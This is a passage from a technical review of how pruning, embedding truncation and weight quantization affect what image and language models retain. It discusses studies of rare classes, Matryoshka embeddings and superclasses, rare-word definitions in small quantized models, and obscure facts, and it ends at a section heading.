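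*Compress and Compare* (2024) describes a tool for inspecting compressed models and offers an informal look at such errors. Eight engineers and researchers tried the tool on versions of ResNet-50 and a smaller image network. They considered many of the new mistakes acceptable because the network had confused related classes, such as a Great Dane with another breed, or had named a different object in the picture, such as a coffee pot on a stove. One participant noticed that a compressed model had lost 22 per cent of its accuracy on stoves, apparently because it confused them with microwaves. The study did not count how often each kind of mistake occurred.

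### Rare groups and rare diseases

Most ImageNet classes have broadly similar numbers of training pictures, so the rarity of a class explains little there. In CelebA, by contrast, blond women made up 14 per cent of the training pictures and blond men 0.85 per cent. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), networks trained on CelebA only had to decide whether a person was blond. After the researchers removed 95 per cent of the weights, the share of non-blond men whom the networks called blond rose by about half, from 0.93 to 1.39 per cent. The share for non-blond women rose by only 6 per cent of its original value. The networks answered the same yes-or-no question for men and women, so the fineness of the categories can't explain the difference.

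The pattern depends on the type of error, though. Pruning also made the networks miss more blond people, raising the miss rate by 40 per cent for women but 8 per cent for men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both. The difference was clearer for age, with errors up 36 per cent for older people and 21 per cent for younger ones. When *Compress and Compare* repeated the test with 99 per cent of the weights removed, errors rose by 146 per cent for men and 65 per cent for women, so men, the rarer group, did fare worse overall at that extreme.

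Rarity had a stronger and more regular effect on chest X-rays. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, pruned groups of 30 networks that recognise about 20 conditions, some with fewer than 100 training examples and others with more than 70,000. In both datasets, less pruning was enough to cut the score for rarer diseases by a fifth. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the amount of pruning that caused this loss was 0.61 in one dataset and 0.93 in the other, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

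Holste and colleagues also picked out the 5 per cent of X-rays for which pruned and unpruned networks' predictions of the likely diseases differed most. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common in this group as elsewhere. Six radiologists rated these X-rays as somewhat harder to diagnose, at 2.5 against 2.05 on a five-point scale, but with 240 images the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not group the diseases into broader categories, so their results don't show whether a network that missed a rare lung condition could still recognise a lung problem.

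### The same method on language models

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) applied the voting method to text. The study used BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. It covered eight pruning methods and five levels of pruning, with 30 networks per setting, for a total of 9,840 training runs. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to assign topics to news stories and research abstracts.

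They found exemplars in every setting. Removing 20 per cent of BERT's weights changed the majority answer for 3 to 10 per cent of the film reviews, depending on the method. As with pictures, the exemplars were generally harder than average for the unpruned networks, and pruning lowered accuracy on them more than on the full test set. They were also slightly harder to read by standard formulas. In the sentence task, BERT's exemplars were on average at most 2 per cent longer than other texts and had at most 6 per cent more difficult words.

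Rarity did not play the same role in the language study's two topic tasks as it did in the X-rays. Exemplars occurred in both common and rare classes, roughly in proportion to the number of texts in each, except in the most common classes. The study therefore confirms that pruning changes the answers to a hard subset of items, but it does not support rarity as the general cause.

Tropeano and colleagues did not test whether pruning affects fine distinctions more than coarse ones. The reviews had only two labels, positive and negative, and the researchers did not group the news and research topics into broader categories. One of their examples is a coarse error. The unpruned networks correctly classified "a woman is painting" as following from a sentence about a woman painting a mural, but the pruned ones labelled the two sentences a contradiction. The researchers also left out large models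 that write text, because repeating the experiment on them would have taken too much computing time.

### Datasets with finer classes

A more recent pruning study comes closer to testing whether compression erases fine distinctions, because it covers datasets with both broad and narrow classes. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) removed neurons and attention heads from modern image networks without retraining them. To classify a picture, they looked up the training pictures that the network represented most similarly. They measured pruning by the share of computation it saved.

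When pruned by 60 per cent, the large network SigLIPv2 lost more than 30 points of accuracy on each of three fine-grained datasets, which cover aircraft models, flower species and dishes. It lost 17 points on ImageNet and at most 9.1 on two sets of aerial and satellite images with broader classes. Another network, DINOv3, lost 5.6 points on ImageNet but 16.4 on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

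There are substantial exceptions. SigLIPv2 also lost no more than 9.1 points on a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, which is as fine-grained as the flowers, and DINOv3 gained 7.7 points on flowers at 50 per cent pruning. Simoncini and colleagues, discussing a similar result on the breeds for a third network, suggest that the breeds may survive because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs and the pruning method used similar pictures to decide what to keep. If so, familiarity would matter more than how fine the categories are. The datasets also differ in pictures, difficulty and the accuracy expected from random guessing, so fineness alone may not explain the uneven losses.

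## Image embeddings cut to fewer dimensions

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, studied compression that shortens a network's description of a picture. They came closer than the pruning studies to grading the same pictures by both exact class and broad category.

An image network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses a class. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, so a search engine can store one embedding per picture and compare them to find similar pictures. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, or dimensions. Full embeddings for ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures take up about 10 GB, while embeddings with eight dimensions take up 40 MB.

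### Training one embedding to work at several lengths

Matryoshka training, named after nested Russian dolls, makes the beginning of the list usable on its own. Kusupati and colleagues chose nine lengths, doubling from 8 to 2,048. At each length *m*, a separate classifier has to pick one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes using only the first *m* numbers. Training minimises the sum of all the classifiers' losses:

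$$\min_{W,\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{m \in \{8,16,\dots,2048\}} c_m\, \mathcal{L}\big(W^{(m)} F(x_i;\theta)_{1:m};\ y_i\big)$$

Here *F* is the network with weights θ, and the subscript 1:*m* means the first *m* numbers of its embedding of picture *x*. *W* is the classifier for that length, and the loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class *y* a low probability. The factors *c* set the importance of each length, and the researchers left them all at 1. The first eight numbers affect all nine losses and the last 1,024 affect only one, so training concentrates the most useful information in the first numbers.

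None of these losses rewards a network for getting the broad category right when the exact label is wrong. If the picture shows a robin, giving probability to "goldfinch" raises the loss as much as giving it to "truck", even when the embedding is cut to eight numbers. Any tendency to keep broad categories must therefore come from the pictures and the network.

### Exact classes and superclasses

The documentation for the software library robustness, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, explains how to build broad categories, or superclasses, by choosing general entries in WordNet and grouping the ImageNet classes under them. Kusupati and colleagues used 30 superclasses, including garments, furniture, songbirds and terriers, with a 31st label, "reject", for anything else. For comparison, they trained a separate network for each embedding length. The table gives accuracy in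 per cent.

| Numbers kept | Exact class, Matryoshka | Exact class, separate networks | Superclass, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.63 | 65.29 | 85.57 |
| 16 | 73.53 | 72.85 | 88.67 |
| 32 | 75.03 | 74.60 | 89.48 |
| 64 | 75.82 | 75.27 | 89.82 |
| 256 | 76.47 | 75.71 | 90.11 |
| 2,048 | 76.80 | 76.87 | 90.21 |

Cutting the Matryoshka network's embeddings from 2,048 numbers to 8 lowers its accuracy by 10.2 points on exact classes but only 4.6 on superclasses. It keeps 87 per cent of its exact-class accuracy and 95 per cent of its superclass accuracy, which is abstraction drift. The separately trained networks showed the same pattern, with slightly lower superclass accuracy throughout, so the drift doesn't depend on the nesting.

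Most of the accuracy loss comes at the shortest lengths. Cutting the embedding to 64 numbers, a thirty-second of its length, lowers exact-class accuracy by one point and superclass accuracy by less than half a point. The network can represent distinctions as combinations of numbers, so it doesn't need a separate number for each one. Signs alone give eight numbers 256 possible combinations, but give four numbers only 16. In their reply to the reviewers of *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, the researchers reported exact-class accuracy of 58.7 per cent for a network trained down to six numbers and 27.3 per cent for one trained down to four. They gave no superclass scores at these lengths, where any difference between the two levels should be easiest to see.

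### Correcting for the easier task

Random guessing scores 0.1 per cent with 1,000 labels and about 3 per cent with 31. Subtracting these baselines from the scores hardly changes the result, with retention still at 87 per cent for the 1,000 labels and 95 per cent for the 31. Always giving the most common label could score higher than guessing, but using that as the baseline would close the gap only if one of the 31 labels covered more than 55 per cent of the test pictures.

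Sibling errors, which confuse two classes in the same superclass, matter more because they count as correct at the superclass level. If the new mistakes had been spread at random over the 1,000 classes, few would have landed in the right superclass, and superclass accuracy would have dropped to about 80 per cent. It dropped only to 85.6 per cent, so the short embedding preserves information about coarse categories.

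However, most of the full embedding's mistakes were already sibling errors. The two scores imply that about 58 per cent of its wrong answers fell in the right superclass, compared with 57 per cent at eight numbers. Cutting the embedding to eight numbers raised the error rate from 23.2 to 33.4 per cent for exact classes and from 9.8 to 14.4 per cent for superclasses, an increase of nearly half in both cases. Superclass accuracy fell less than exact-class accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts, but the errors did not shift towards siblings.

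These proportions are approximate because the superclass test used only part of the validation set, while the exact-class scores cover all of it. The superclasses also vary in breadth. Terriers, hounds, sporting dogs and sheepdogs are separate superclasses, so confusing a terrier with a hound counts as a coarse error. A single superclass for dogs would have raised the coarse score at every length.

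### Which classes need the extra numbers

Results for individual superclasses differ widely from the average. Accuracy on garments rose by up to 11 per cent when the embedding grew from 8 to 16 numbers, which Kusupati and colleagues attribute to the extra numbers helping to tell one garment from another. Accuracy on songbirds was already high with 8 numbers, and the researchers suggest this is because the birds stand out clearly from the background. Songbird species are as fine a set of classes as types of garment, so the fineness of the classes doesn't by itself predict how much accuracy is lost.

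The mistakes at short lengths resembled those of the pruned networks. Some were sibling errors, such as naming the wrong species of snake. In others, the network identified a different object in a crowded photograph. Given a picture of a doll in a sweatshirt, it answered "sunglasses" with embeddings of 8 and 16 numbers, apparently in response to the doll's eyes, and identified the sweatshirt only with longer ones. For 4.6 per cent of the pictures, however, a shorter version of the embedding gave the right class when the full one did not.

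Rarity had a much stronger effect in another test, in which the network classified a stream of pictures from both ImageNet classes and new classes. Frequent classes had more than 50 pictures in the stream, and infrequent classes had fewer.

| Type of class | Accuracy with 2,048 numbers | Accuracy with 8 numbers | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ImageNet, frequent | 85.60 | 71.75 | 84% |
| In ImageNet, infrequent | 70.34 | 38.29 | 54% |
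| New, frequent | 36.83 | 10.70 | 29% |
| New, infrequent | 12.88 | 0.19 | 1% |

Kusupati and colleagues suggest that a network needs more dimensions to separate classes when it has seen few examples of each. But the classes with the lowest retention were also the hardest for the full embedding, so this test can't show whether the cause was too few examples or the difficulty of the classes. The test also has no score for coarse categories. It does show that the loss on unfamiliar classes can be larger than the ten points lost in the main test.

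### Cutting an ordinary embedding

The short embeddings above work because the researchers trained the network to produce them. The researchers also shortened an ordinary 2,048-number embedding after training. They then gave each test picture the class of the training picture with the most similar embedding. Accuracy was 71.2 per cent with the full embedding, 19.1 per cent with its eight strongest components, and 2.4 per cent with eight of its numbers chosen at random. A network trained from the start to use eight numbers reached 58.9 per cent, and the Matryoshka network reached 62.2 per cent with eight. The 256 strongest components of the ordinary embedding were nearly as accurate as the full embedding, at 70.7 per cent.

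This matches the contrast between damage with and without retraining in Jarvis and colleagues' simulation. Cutting a finished embedding is the closer parallel to rounding a finished model, but the researchers didn't measure how well the cut embeddings identified superclasses. An embedding that gets 19 per cent of the exact classes right may still separate birds from furniture very well.

Even that parallel is limited, because all these tests keep the network's weights at full precision and cut the embedding only after the picture has passed through every layer. Rounding the weights to 4 bits disturbs each layer but leaves the embedding at its full length. The superclass test therefore shows what information survives when an intact network's embedding is cut to a few dimensions, not how much 4-bit weights would lose at either level.

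### Are the embeddings hierarchical?

Kusupati and colleagues concluded that a Matryoshka embedding "naturally captures the underlying hierarchy of the class labels". Two of them later tested this more strictly. Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati (2023), in *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?*, built 12 sets of ImageNet pictures, each with 10 or 17 superclasses of two classes each. One superclass was bears, made up of sloth bears and American black bears. A program that saw no labels grouped the pictures by how similar their embeddings were, and the researchers checked how well the groups matched the real classes and superclasses.

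Shen and colleagues compared Matryoshka embeddings with separately trained ones and with a full embedding reduced to its strongest components. On the three standard datasets, the Matryoshka embeddings recovered the exact classes best above 64 dimensions, while all three types recovered superclasses equally well. On five datasets with very diverse categories, the ordinary embeddings recovered superclasses better when the embeddings were long. On four datasets of closely related categories, such as wolves, wild dogs and domestic dogs, the Matryoshka embeddings had some advantage for both classes and superclasses, but not at every length. Shen and colleagues concluded that Matryoshka embeddings capture hierarchy no better than ordinary ones.

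That result is consistent with the superclass test, where the separately trained networks also lost coarse accuracy slowly. Together, the two results suggest that ordinary training on exact classes already places related classes near each other, and that nesting adds little to this. This mildly supports the hypothesis, because the drift seen at short lengths would then not be specific to one training method.

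### Category trees from text embeddings

Matryoshka training has since spread to text, image generation and models that handle both text and images, as *MIPIC* (2026) describes. Tests on text suggest a similar difference between broad and specific tasks. In *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), shorter embeddings were only slightly worse for classifying and clustering texts, but considerably worse for retrieval (finding the texts that answer a query). *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that embeddings cut from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 usually formed clusters at least as compact and well separated as the full embeddings. Neither comparison scores the same answer at both a coarse and a fine level, and compact clusters may not match real categories.

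Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, looked for real category trees in three text embedding models. For each concept, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. The first dimensions of the embedding scored higher than the same number of dimensions from a shuffled embedding in 141 of 160 comparisons, and they also tended to score higher than the last dimensions. The first dimensions therefore hold more information about categories than the rest, which is the aim of Matryoshka training. The advantage also appeared at the narrowest level of the tree, so it is not evidence that broad categories survive better than narrow ones.

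A small extra layer, trained on known links between Wikipedia categories, was used to build trees from the embeddings. Without further training, the same layer organised 61 research subjects into a tree that scored 0.931 out of 1 for overall similarity to the real one. That tree reproduced only 18 of the 60 actual links, so a tree can score highly for a roughly correct shape even when many subjects are under the wrong parent.

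Changing the length of the embedding rearranged most of the Wikipedia tree. Kim and Joe found that 99 per cent of the concepts changed parents across the five lengths they compared, and that the trees from any two lengths had less than 18 per cent of their links in common. "Mathematics" gained subcategories as the embedding got longer, from one at 64 dimensions to 19 at 256 and 68 at 768, but a shorter embedding did not simply produce the same tree with the finer categories removed.

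## Rare words in small quantized language models

Singh and colleagues tested models with rounded weights rather than shortened embeddings, using the files that people download to run on their own computers. They compared 27 language models with between 0.35 billion and 14 billion weights. They tested published versions of each model at decreasing levels of precision, down to a 2-bit format called Q2_K, which uses about 2.6 bits per weight. They used 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", "gasconade" and "recondite".

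Rare words are a natural place to look for abstraction drift. For example, a model damaged by quantization might still identify a dirge as a piece of music but no longer associate it with funerals.

### Two probes

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to suggest the words, and fixed the list before testing any model on it. They then confirmed that the words exist and are rare, using independent dictionaries and word counts. The median word on the list occurs about once per 4.5 million words of ordinary text.

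In the first probe, the researchers asked for exactly three sentences on a given topic that naturally included the word without defining it. They ran each file three times per word and passed an answer if the word appeared in it. They did not score whether the sentences used the word correctly. In the second probe, they asked for a definition in one concise sentence. The model always output its most probable next token, so each file gave one fixed definition per word and the researchers could compare the same 429 words before and after compression.

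The definition probe offers no options to choose from, so a model is unlikely to pass it by guessing. The sentence probe is much easier because the prompt contains the word and the model can copy it. A model that passes the sentence probe but fails the definition probe can still produce the word, but it may not know even roughly what the word means, so the two probes are not coarse and fine versions of the same question.

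### Scoring the definitions

A simple program ignored word endings and accepted a definition if it contained any of about seven approved synonyms or phrases. For "allay", the list was "soothe", "ease", "relieve", "reduce", "alleviate" and "lessen". An earlier version accepted only one synonym per word and rejected so many correct definitions that no full-precision model scored above 46 per cent. With the longer lists, the full-precision models scored between 62 and 94 per cent.

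To measure the program's remaining errors, the researchers had two AI judges grade all 98,409 definitions as correct or incorrect. The judges saw only the word and the definition, in shuffled order. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, which made none of the tested models, and the second was Google's Gemma 4. They agreed on 96.2 per cent of the definitions. A person then looked up the words for 65 of the definitions in three dictionaries, graded the definitions without seeing the program's verdicts, and agreed with each judge on 62.

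The program's scores averaged about 10 points below the main judge's. Because the program was too strict both before and after compression, most of this gap cancels out, and the two methods' estimates of the relative loss differed by only 2.5 points on average. However, the kind of mistake the program made changed with compression. For models with fewer than two billion weights, the main judge also accepted 95 per cent of the definitions the program accepted at full precision, but only 79 per cent at 2 bits. The remaining fifth or so at 2 bits contained an approved word but were still wrong.

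### Losses by model size

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed each probe at full precision and at 2 bits for 13 of the models. The smallest Granite model has no 2-bit file, so its row uses 3 bits.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Included the word | Defined the word | Retention of definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-350M | 0.35 | 75 → 76 | 62 → 32 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 60 → 71 | 68 → 54 | 80% |
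| LFM2-700M | 0.7 | 93 → 85 | 69 → 40 | 58% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 | 91 → 89 | 84 → 48 | 56% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 1.2 | 95 → 92 | 72 → 51 | 70% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 | 97 → 93 | 72 → 37 | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 89 → 58 | 82 → 32 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78 → 53 | 87 → 29 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 92 → 90 | 89 → 81 | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 96 → 92 | 89 → 77 | 86% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 94 → 59 | 91 → 52 | 57% |
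| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 95 → 91 | 90 → 87 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 87 | 98% |

Every model with fewer than two billion weights lost between 20 and 67 per cent of its definition score. Granite-4.0-H-1B is the clearest case, because it kept including the words almost as often as before while the number it could define fell from 362 to 204, with 179 words lost and 21 gained. Qwen2.5-0.5B appeared to improve on the first probe only because it repeated the word. At 2 bits, 43 per cent of its outputs contained the word at least three times.

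Most models with more than about three billion weights kept at least 86 per cent of their definition score. Phi-4-mini was an exception, and three other models stopped working altogether at 2 bits. Excluding those three, the rank correlation between a model's size and how much of its definition score it kept was 0.72. The larger model also did better than the smaller one in five of the six families that came in several sizes. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, saw the same tendency within families when they tested milder quantization on factual questions, though the losses they measured were modest.

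The number of weights a model stores seems to matter more than the number it uses for each token. LFM2-8B-A1B stores 8.3 billion weights but uses only about 1.5 billion of them per token. It lost 9 per cent of its definitions, a loss similar to a large model's, while small models that use a similar number of weights per token lost 30 per cent or more.

People who download the default 4-bit file, Q4_K_M, mostly avoid these losses. It caused no significant loss of definitions in any of the 27 models with at least a billion weights, though two of the three smaller models lost 8 and 13 per cent. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) found a similar pattern in programming tests. Q4_K_M versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with at least 1.5 billion weights scored within three points of the highest-precision versions tested.

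At 3 bits, 22 of the 51 files that Singh and colleagues tested had a significant loss, usually of 4 to 8 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B did much worse. Its definition score fell from 89 to 47 per cent, although it still wrote fluent English and included the word in 83 per cent of its answers.

### What a file's label leaves open

The three unusable 2-bit files, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B, each lost more than 97 per cent of their score on both probes. All 1,287 of the Qwen file's outputs on the sentence probe were meaningless strings, such as runs of digits or fragments in mixed scripts. Such a file can't show whether coarse knowledge outlasts fine knowledge, because it has lost both. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, distinguish this kind of breakdown, in which parts of the network stop functioning, from the gradual build-up of rounding noise.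 The argument that mild noise should make a model confuse canaries with robins before it confuses them with salmon applies only to the gradual kind.

Singh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the three files were faulty or the models could not work at 2 bits. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, rebuilt the official files for Phi-3.5 and a coding relative of Qwen2.5-3B from the original weights. The rebuilt weights matched the official ones exactly, so the files were not corrupted. But their makers had not used an importance matrix, a set of measurements from running the model on sample text that shows which weights need the most careful rounding. With one, the 2-bit coding model solved between 106 and 113 of 164 programming tasks, up from 0 and not far below the 4-bit file's 132. A 2-bit Phi-3.5 file made with an importance matrix solved 34, compared with 0 for the official file and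 74 at 4 bits. At least some of the collapse at 2 bits therefore comes from how the files are made.

Files with the same label can also differ in milder ways. Singh and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.2-1B from Ollama and from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. At 2 bits, Ollama's version lost 61 per cent of its definitions and Unsloth's lost 44 per cent. Unsloth's Q4_K_M file lost 5 per cent, while Ollama's gained slightly.

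Rounding may not explain the whole gap. The two versions had the same perplexity at 16 bits, yet they worded only 63 of the 429 definitions identically. One possible reason is the chat template, the markup showing where a user's message begins and ends. In *Broken on Arrival*, two files of another coding model had no template, and supplying the right one raised their scores from 16 and 18 to 98 and 101 out of 164.

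The label "Q4_K_M" names a mixture of formats, but files with that label can differ because publishers can vary the mixture and the sample text used to compute the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its file exactly. Not every such difference affects quality. One setting, related to how the computer rounds intermediate results, changes the stored values but altered perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

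The actual number of bits per weight also depends on the model. In Patodiya's measurements of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 2-bit file of the largest version averaged 3.16 bits per weight because some parts stay at higher precision. The 3-bit file of the smallest version averaged 5.66. Its matrices have rows of 896 weights, which do not divide evenly into the blocks of 256 that these formats require, so most of the matrices fall back to a 4-bit format. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 80 per cent of its definitions while a related model three times its size kept 33 per cent. If Qwen2.5-0.5B has the same layout as its coding version, its "2-bit" file was mostly in a 4-bit format.

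The final letter of a label also matters. Kurt's 3-bit files of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 3.4 GiB for the S version to 4.0 GiB for the L. In the rare-word study, 12 of the 22 significant losses at 3 bits occurred in S versions.

### Rarity, difficulty and vocabulary

Writing a definition is harder than copying a word, so compression might damage definitions more even when the words are common. To check this, Singh and colleagues gave 11 of the models the same definition task with 100 common words, whose median frequency is about 400 times that of the rare words. The table shows the change in the definition score at 2 bits, or at 3 bits for the smallest model.

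| Model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-350M | −47% | −3% |
| LFM2-700M | −42% | +4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | −44% | −12% |
| LFM2-1.2B | −30% | −13% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −49% | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61% | −30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −67% | −37% |

All eight small models lost more of the rare words than of the common ones, and the difference was significant in six. The two models at the bottom of the table also lost about a third of the common words. The control had only 100 words, so it could easily miss a real loss of several per cent in the other models.

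Even within the list of rare words, models tended to lose the rarest ones more often. Among the words it could define at full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 57 per cent of the rarest third and 37 per cent of the least rare third. For LFM2-1.2B, the figures were 51 and 21 per cent. The trend was significant in six of the seven small models with a 2-bit file. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose file may not have been truly 2-bit. Over all 429 words, the trend was weaker and significant in only two models, but that count includes words a model could not define even at full precision and so could not lose.

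The common-word control shows that the difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation, but the difficulty of the individual words still could be. Models are probably less sure about "gasconade" than about "table". Singh and colleagues cite a test of social bias by Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in which quantization changed models' least confident answers three to eleven times as often as their confident ones. The rare-word study did not record confidence, so it can't show whether low confidence explains the result. It also did not vary how fine the distinctions were while holding rarity fixed, for example by comparing "dirge" with an equally rare word for a much broader class of things.

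Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary splits rare words into more pieces, which might make them easier to lose in quantization. Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between vocabulary size and the loss of definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.12. Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, lost 5.7 per cent, and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which has 131,000, lost 8.2 per cent. The researchers did not count the pieces in each word, so the way a particular word splits could still matter.

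The researchers suggest that models can still include words they can't define because the format stores the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back again at higher precision, and copying a word from the prompt relies mostly on those matrices. Defining a word depends on the layers in between, which the format compresses most. The researchers did not look inside the models to test this.

### Perplexity and lost definitions

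Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for nine sets of files. The table leaves out the unusable Qwen2.5-3B, whose perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797. The baseline for Granite-4.0-H-7B is an 8-bit file.

| Model at 2 bits | Rise in perplexity | Change in definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18.0% | +1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9% | −20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | −3.6% |
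| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | −43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth) | 93.7% | −43.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9% | −49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3% | −66.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Ollama) | 158.0% | −61.1% |

Perplexity ranked the nine files almost correctly by their loss of definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but it was a poor guide to the size of each loss. Perplexity rose almost equally for Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. Unsloth's Llama lost exactly as many definitions as Granite, though its perplexity rose about twice as much. The same pattern appeared in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results on factual questions.

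Absolute perplexity is also a poor guide to how many rare words a model can define. LFM2.5-1.2B at 3 bits and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2 bits both had a perplexity of about 25, but the first defined 60 per cent of the rare words and the second 29 per cent. Someone choosing a model file from a published perplexity table could avoid a broken one, but couldn't tell whether a working one can still define rare words.

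### Whether wrong definitions keep the category

The study shows that compression removes the meanings of rare words, but it doesn't measure how much of each meaning is lost. Both the program and the judges marked definitions as right or wrong, with no credit for naming the right kind of thing. If compression erases fine distinctions but keeps coarse categories, Granite-4.0-H-1B should still give the right category for most of the 179 words it lost. A wrong definition of "dirge" could be vague ("a piece of music"), a sibling error ("a song for a wedding") or unrelated, and only the first two would count as abstraction drift.

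The paper prints only one wrong definition, in which a compressed model called "dirge" a misspelling of "dire". This answer is unrelated to the word's meaning and doesn't even identify a dirge as music. In the sentence probe, a sentence used "dirge" as a medicine, which also loses the category, but it passed because it contained the word. Singh and colleagues presumably chose a striking example, so it is weak evidence of how often the category survives.

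The scoring gives weak evidence on both sides. Some approved synonyms are broader than the word itself, as "reduce" is for "allay", so the program would accept certain vague definitions. Where it rejected a definition of such a word, the model may have lost even the general idea. But the wrong definitions that the program accepted at 2 bits all contained an approved word, and some may be close to the right meaning, as "to reduce in size" would be for "allay".

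Uncompressed models also write vague definitions, so a quantized model's errors can only be judged fairly against those of its full-precision version. In *Enriching Word Usage Graphs with Cluster Definitions* (2024), 41 per cent of the faulty English definitions were too broad and 32 per cent described the wrong sense of the word. *BLCU-ICALL at SemEval-2022 Task 1* (2022) sorted 200 definitions from a much weaker system and found that 23.5 per cent were under-specified and 52 per cent were incorrect.

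Singh and colleagues have published every definition and both judges' verdicts, so anyone could sort the lost words into these three groups without rerunning a model. If rounding acts like random noise, most of the lost words should get vague or sibling definitions in mildly damaged files, and unrelated definitions in heavily damaged files like the 2-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B.

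## Well-known and obscure facts, where two studies disagree

If the words Singh and colleagues studied were easily lost because they were rare, compression should also remove obscure facts before famous ones. Two studies from 2026 disagree on whether this happens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that compression mainly removes obscure facts. Wu, Semenova and colleagues, in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models keep a larger share of their accuracy on obscure facts than on famous ones.

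### Facts that no other model knows

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models with about 2 to 4 billion weights each. In the main tests, they rounded the activations to 4 bits and left the weights at full precision. Without any text to consult, each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. With well-chosen settings, accuracy on the two sets fell by 10 to 23 per cent, while perplexity rose by only 6 to 16 per cent. Scores fell by at most 6 per cent when the models were given a short passage containing the answer. Rounding the weights to 4 bits as well increased the loss of facts in all four models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the loss on TriviaQA grew from 5.9 to 13.3 points, although perplexity rose only from 8.36 to 8.74.

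The models were losing facts, not just giving more erratic answers. After compression, each model missed 139 to 164 questions it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 it had previously missed. Different settings also tended to make a model start missing the same questions. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when weights are rounded to 3 or 4 bits. Across 50 pairs of quantization methods, the errors on passages of web text had an average correlation of 0.82, so the methods mostly did badly on the same passages.

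Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured how obscure a fact is by counting how many of the other three full-precision models knew it. The models lost 43 to 51 per cent of the facts that none of the others knew. Three of them lost only 6 to 9 per cent of the facts that all the others knew, which gives the ratio of six to eight. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19 per cent of these, but it had only 18 facts that no other model knew, so its ratio is uncertain.

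Compression might erase facts that other models miss because the model was already unsure of them. To test this, the researchers sorted the questions into four groups by how much probability each full-precision model gave to the correct answer. Within each group, the models still lost 38 to 56 per cent of the facts that no other model knew, compared with 9 to 12 per cent of those that all the others knew. In a statistical analysis that included both factors, the odds of losing a fact fell by about half for each additional model that knew it, and confidence added almost nothing to the prediction. This weakens the explanation that these facts are lost because the model was unsure of them, but it doesn't show that rarity is the cause.

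### Comparing the rounding error with random noise

The researchers also replaced the rounding error with two kinds of artificial error. One kept the size of each error but made its sign random. The other was Gaussian noise with the same overall strength. They used a slightly cruder quantization setting for this test. The table shows how many known facts each kind of error removed.

| Error in the activations | Llama-3.2-3B (777 known) | Qwen3-1.7B (499 known) |
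|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 227 | 211 |
| Same sizes, random signs | 242 | 226 |
| Gaussian noise | 506 | 247 |

Randomising the signs made no significant difference, so the damage to stored facts doesn't depend on the direction in which rounding pushes the signals. This supports treating rounding as noise, as in the four-animal example. Gaussian noise did more damage because it spread the same total error differently across the individual signals. On Llama-3.2-3B, it removed more than twice as many facts as the real error did, at nearly the same perplexity (8.94 against 8.84).

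### Rotation as a repair

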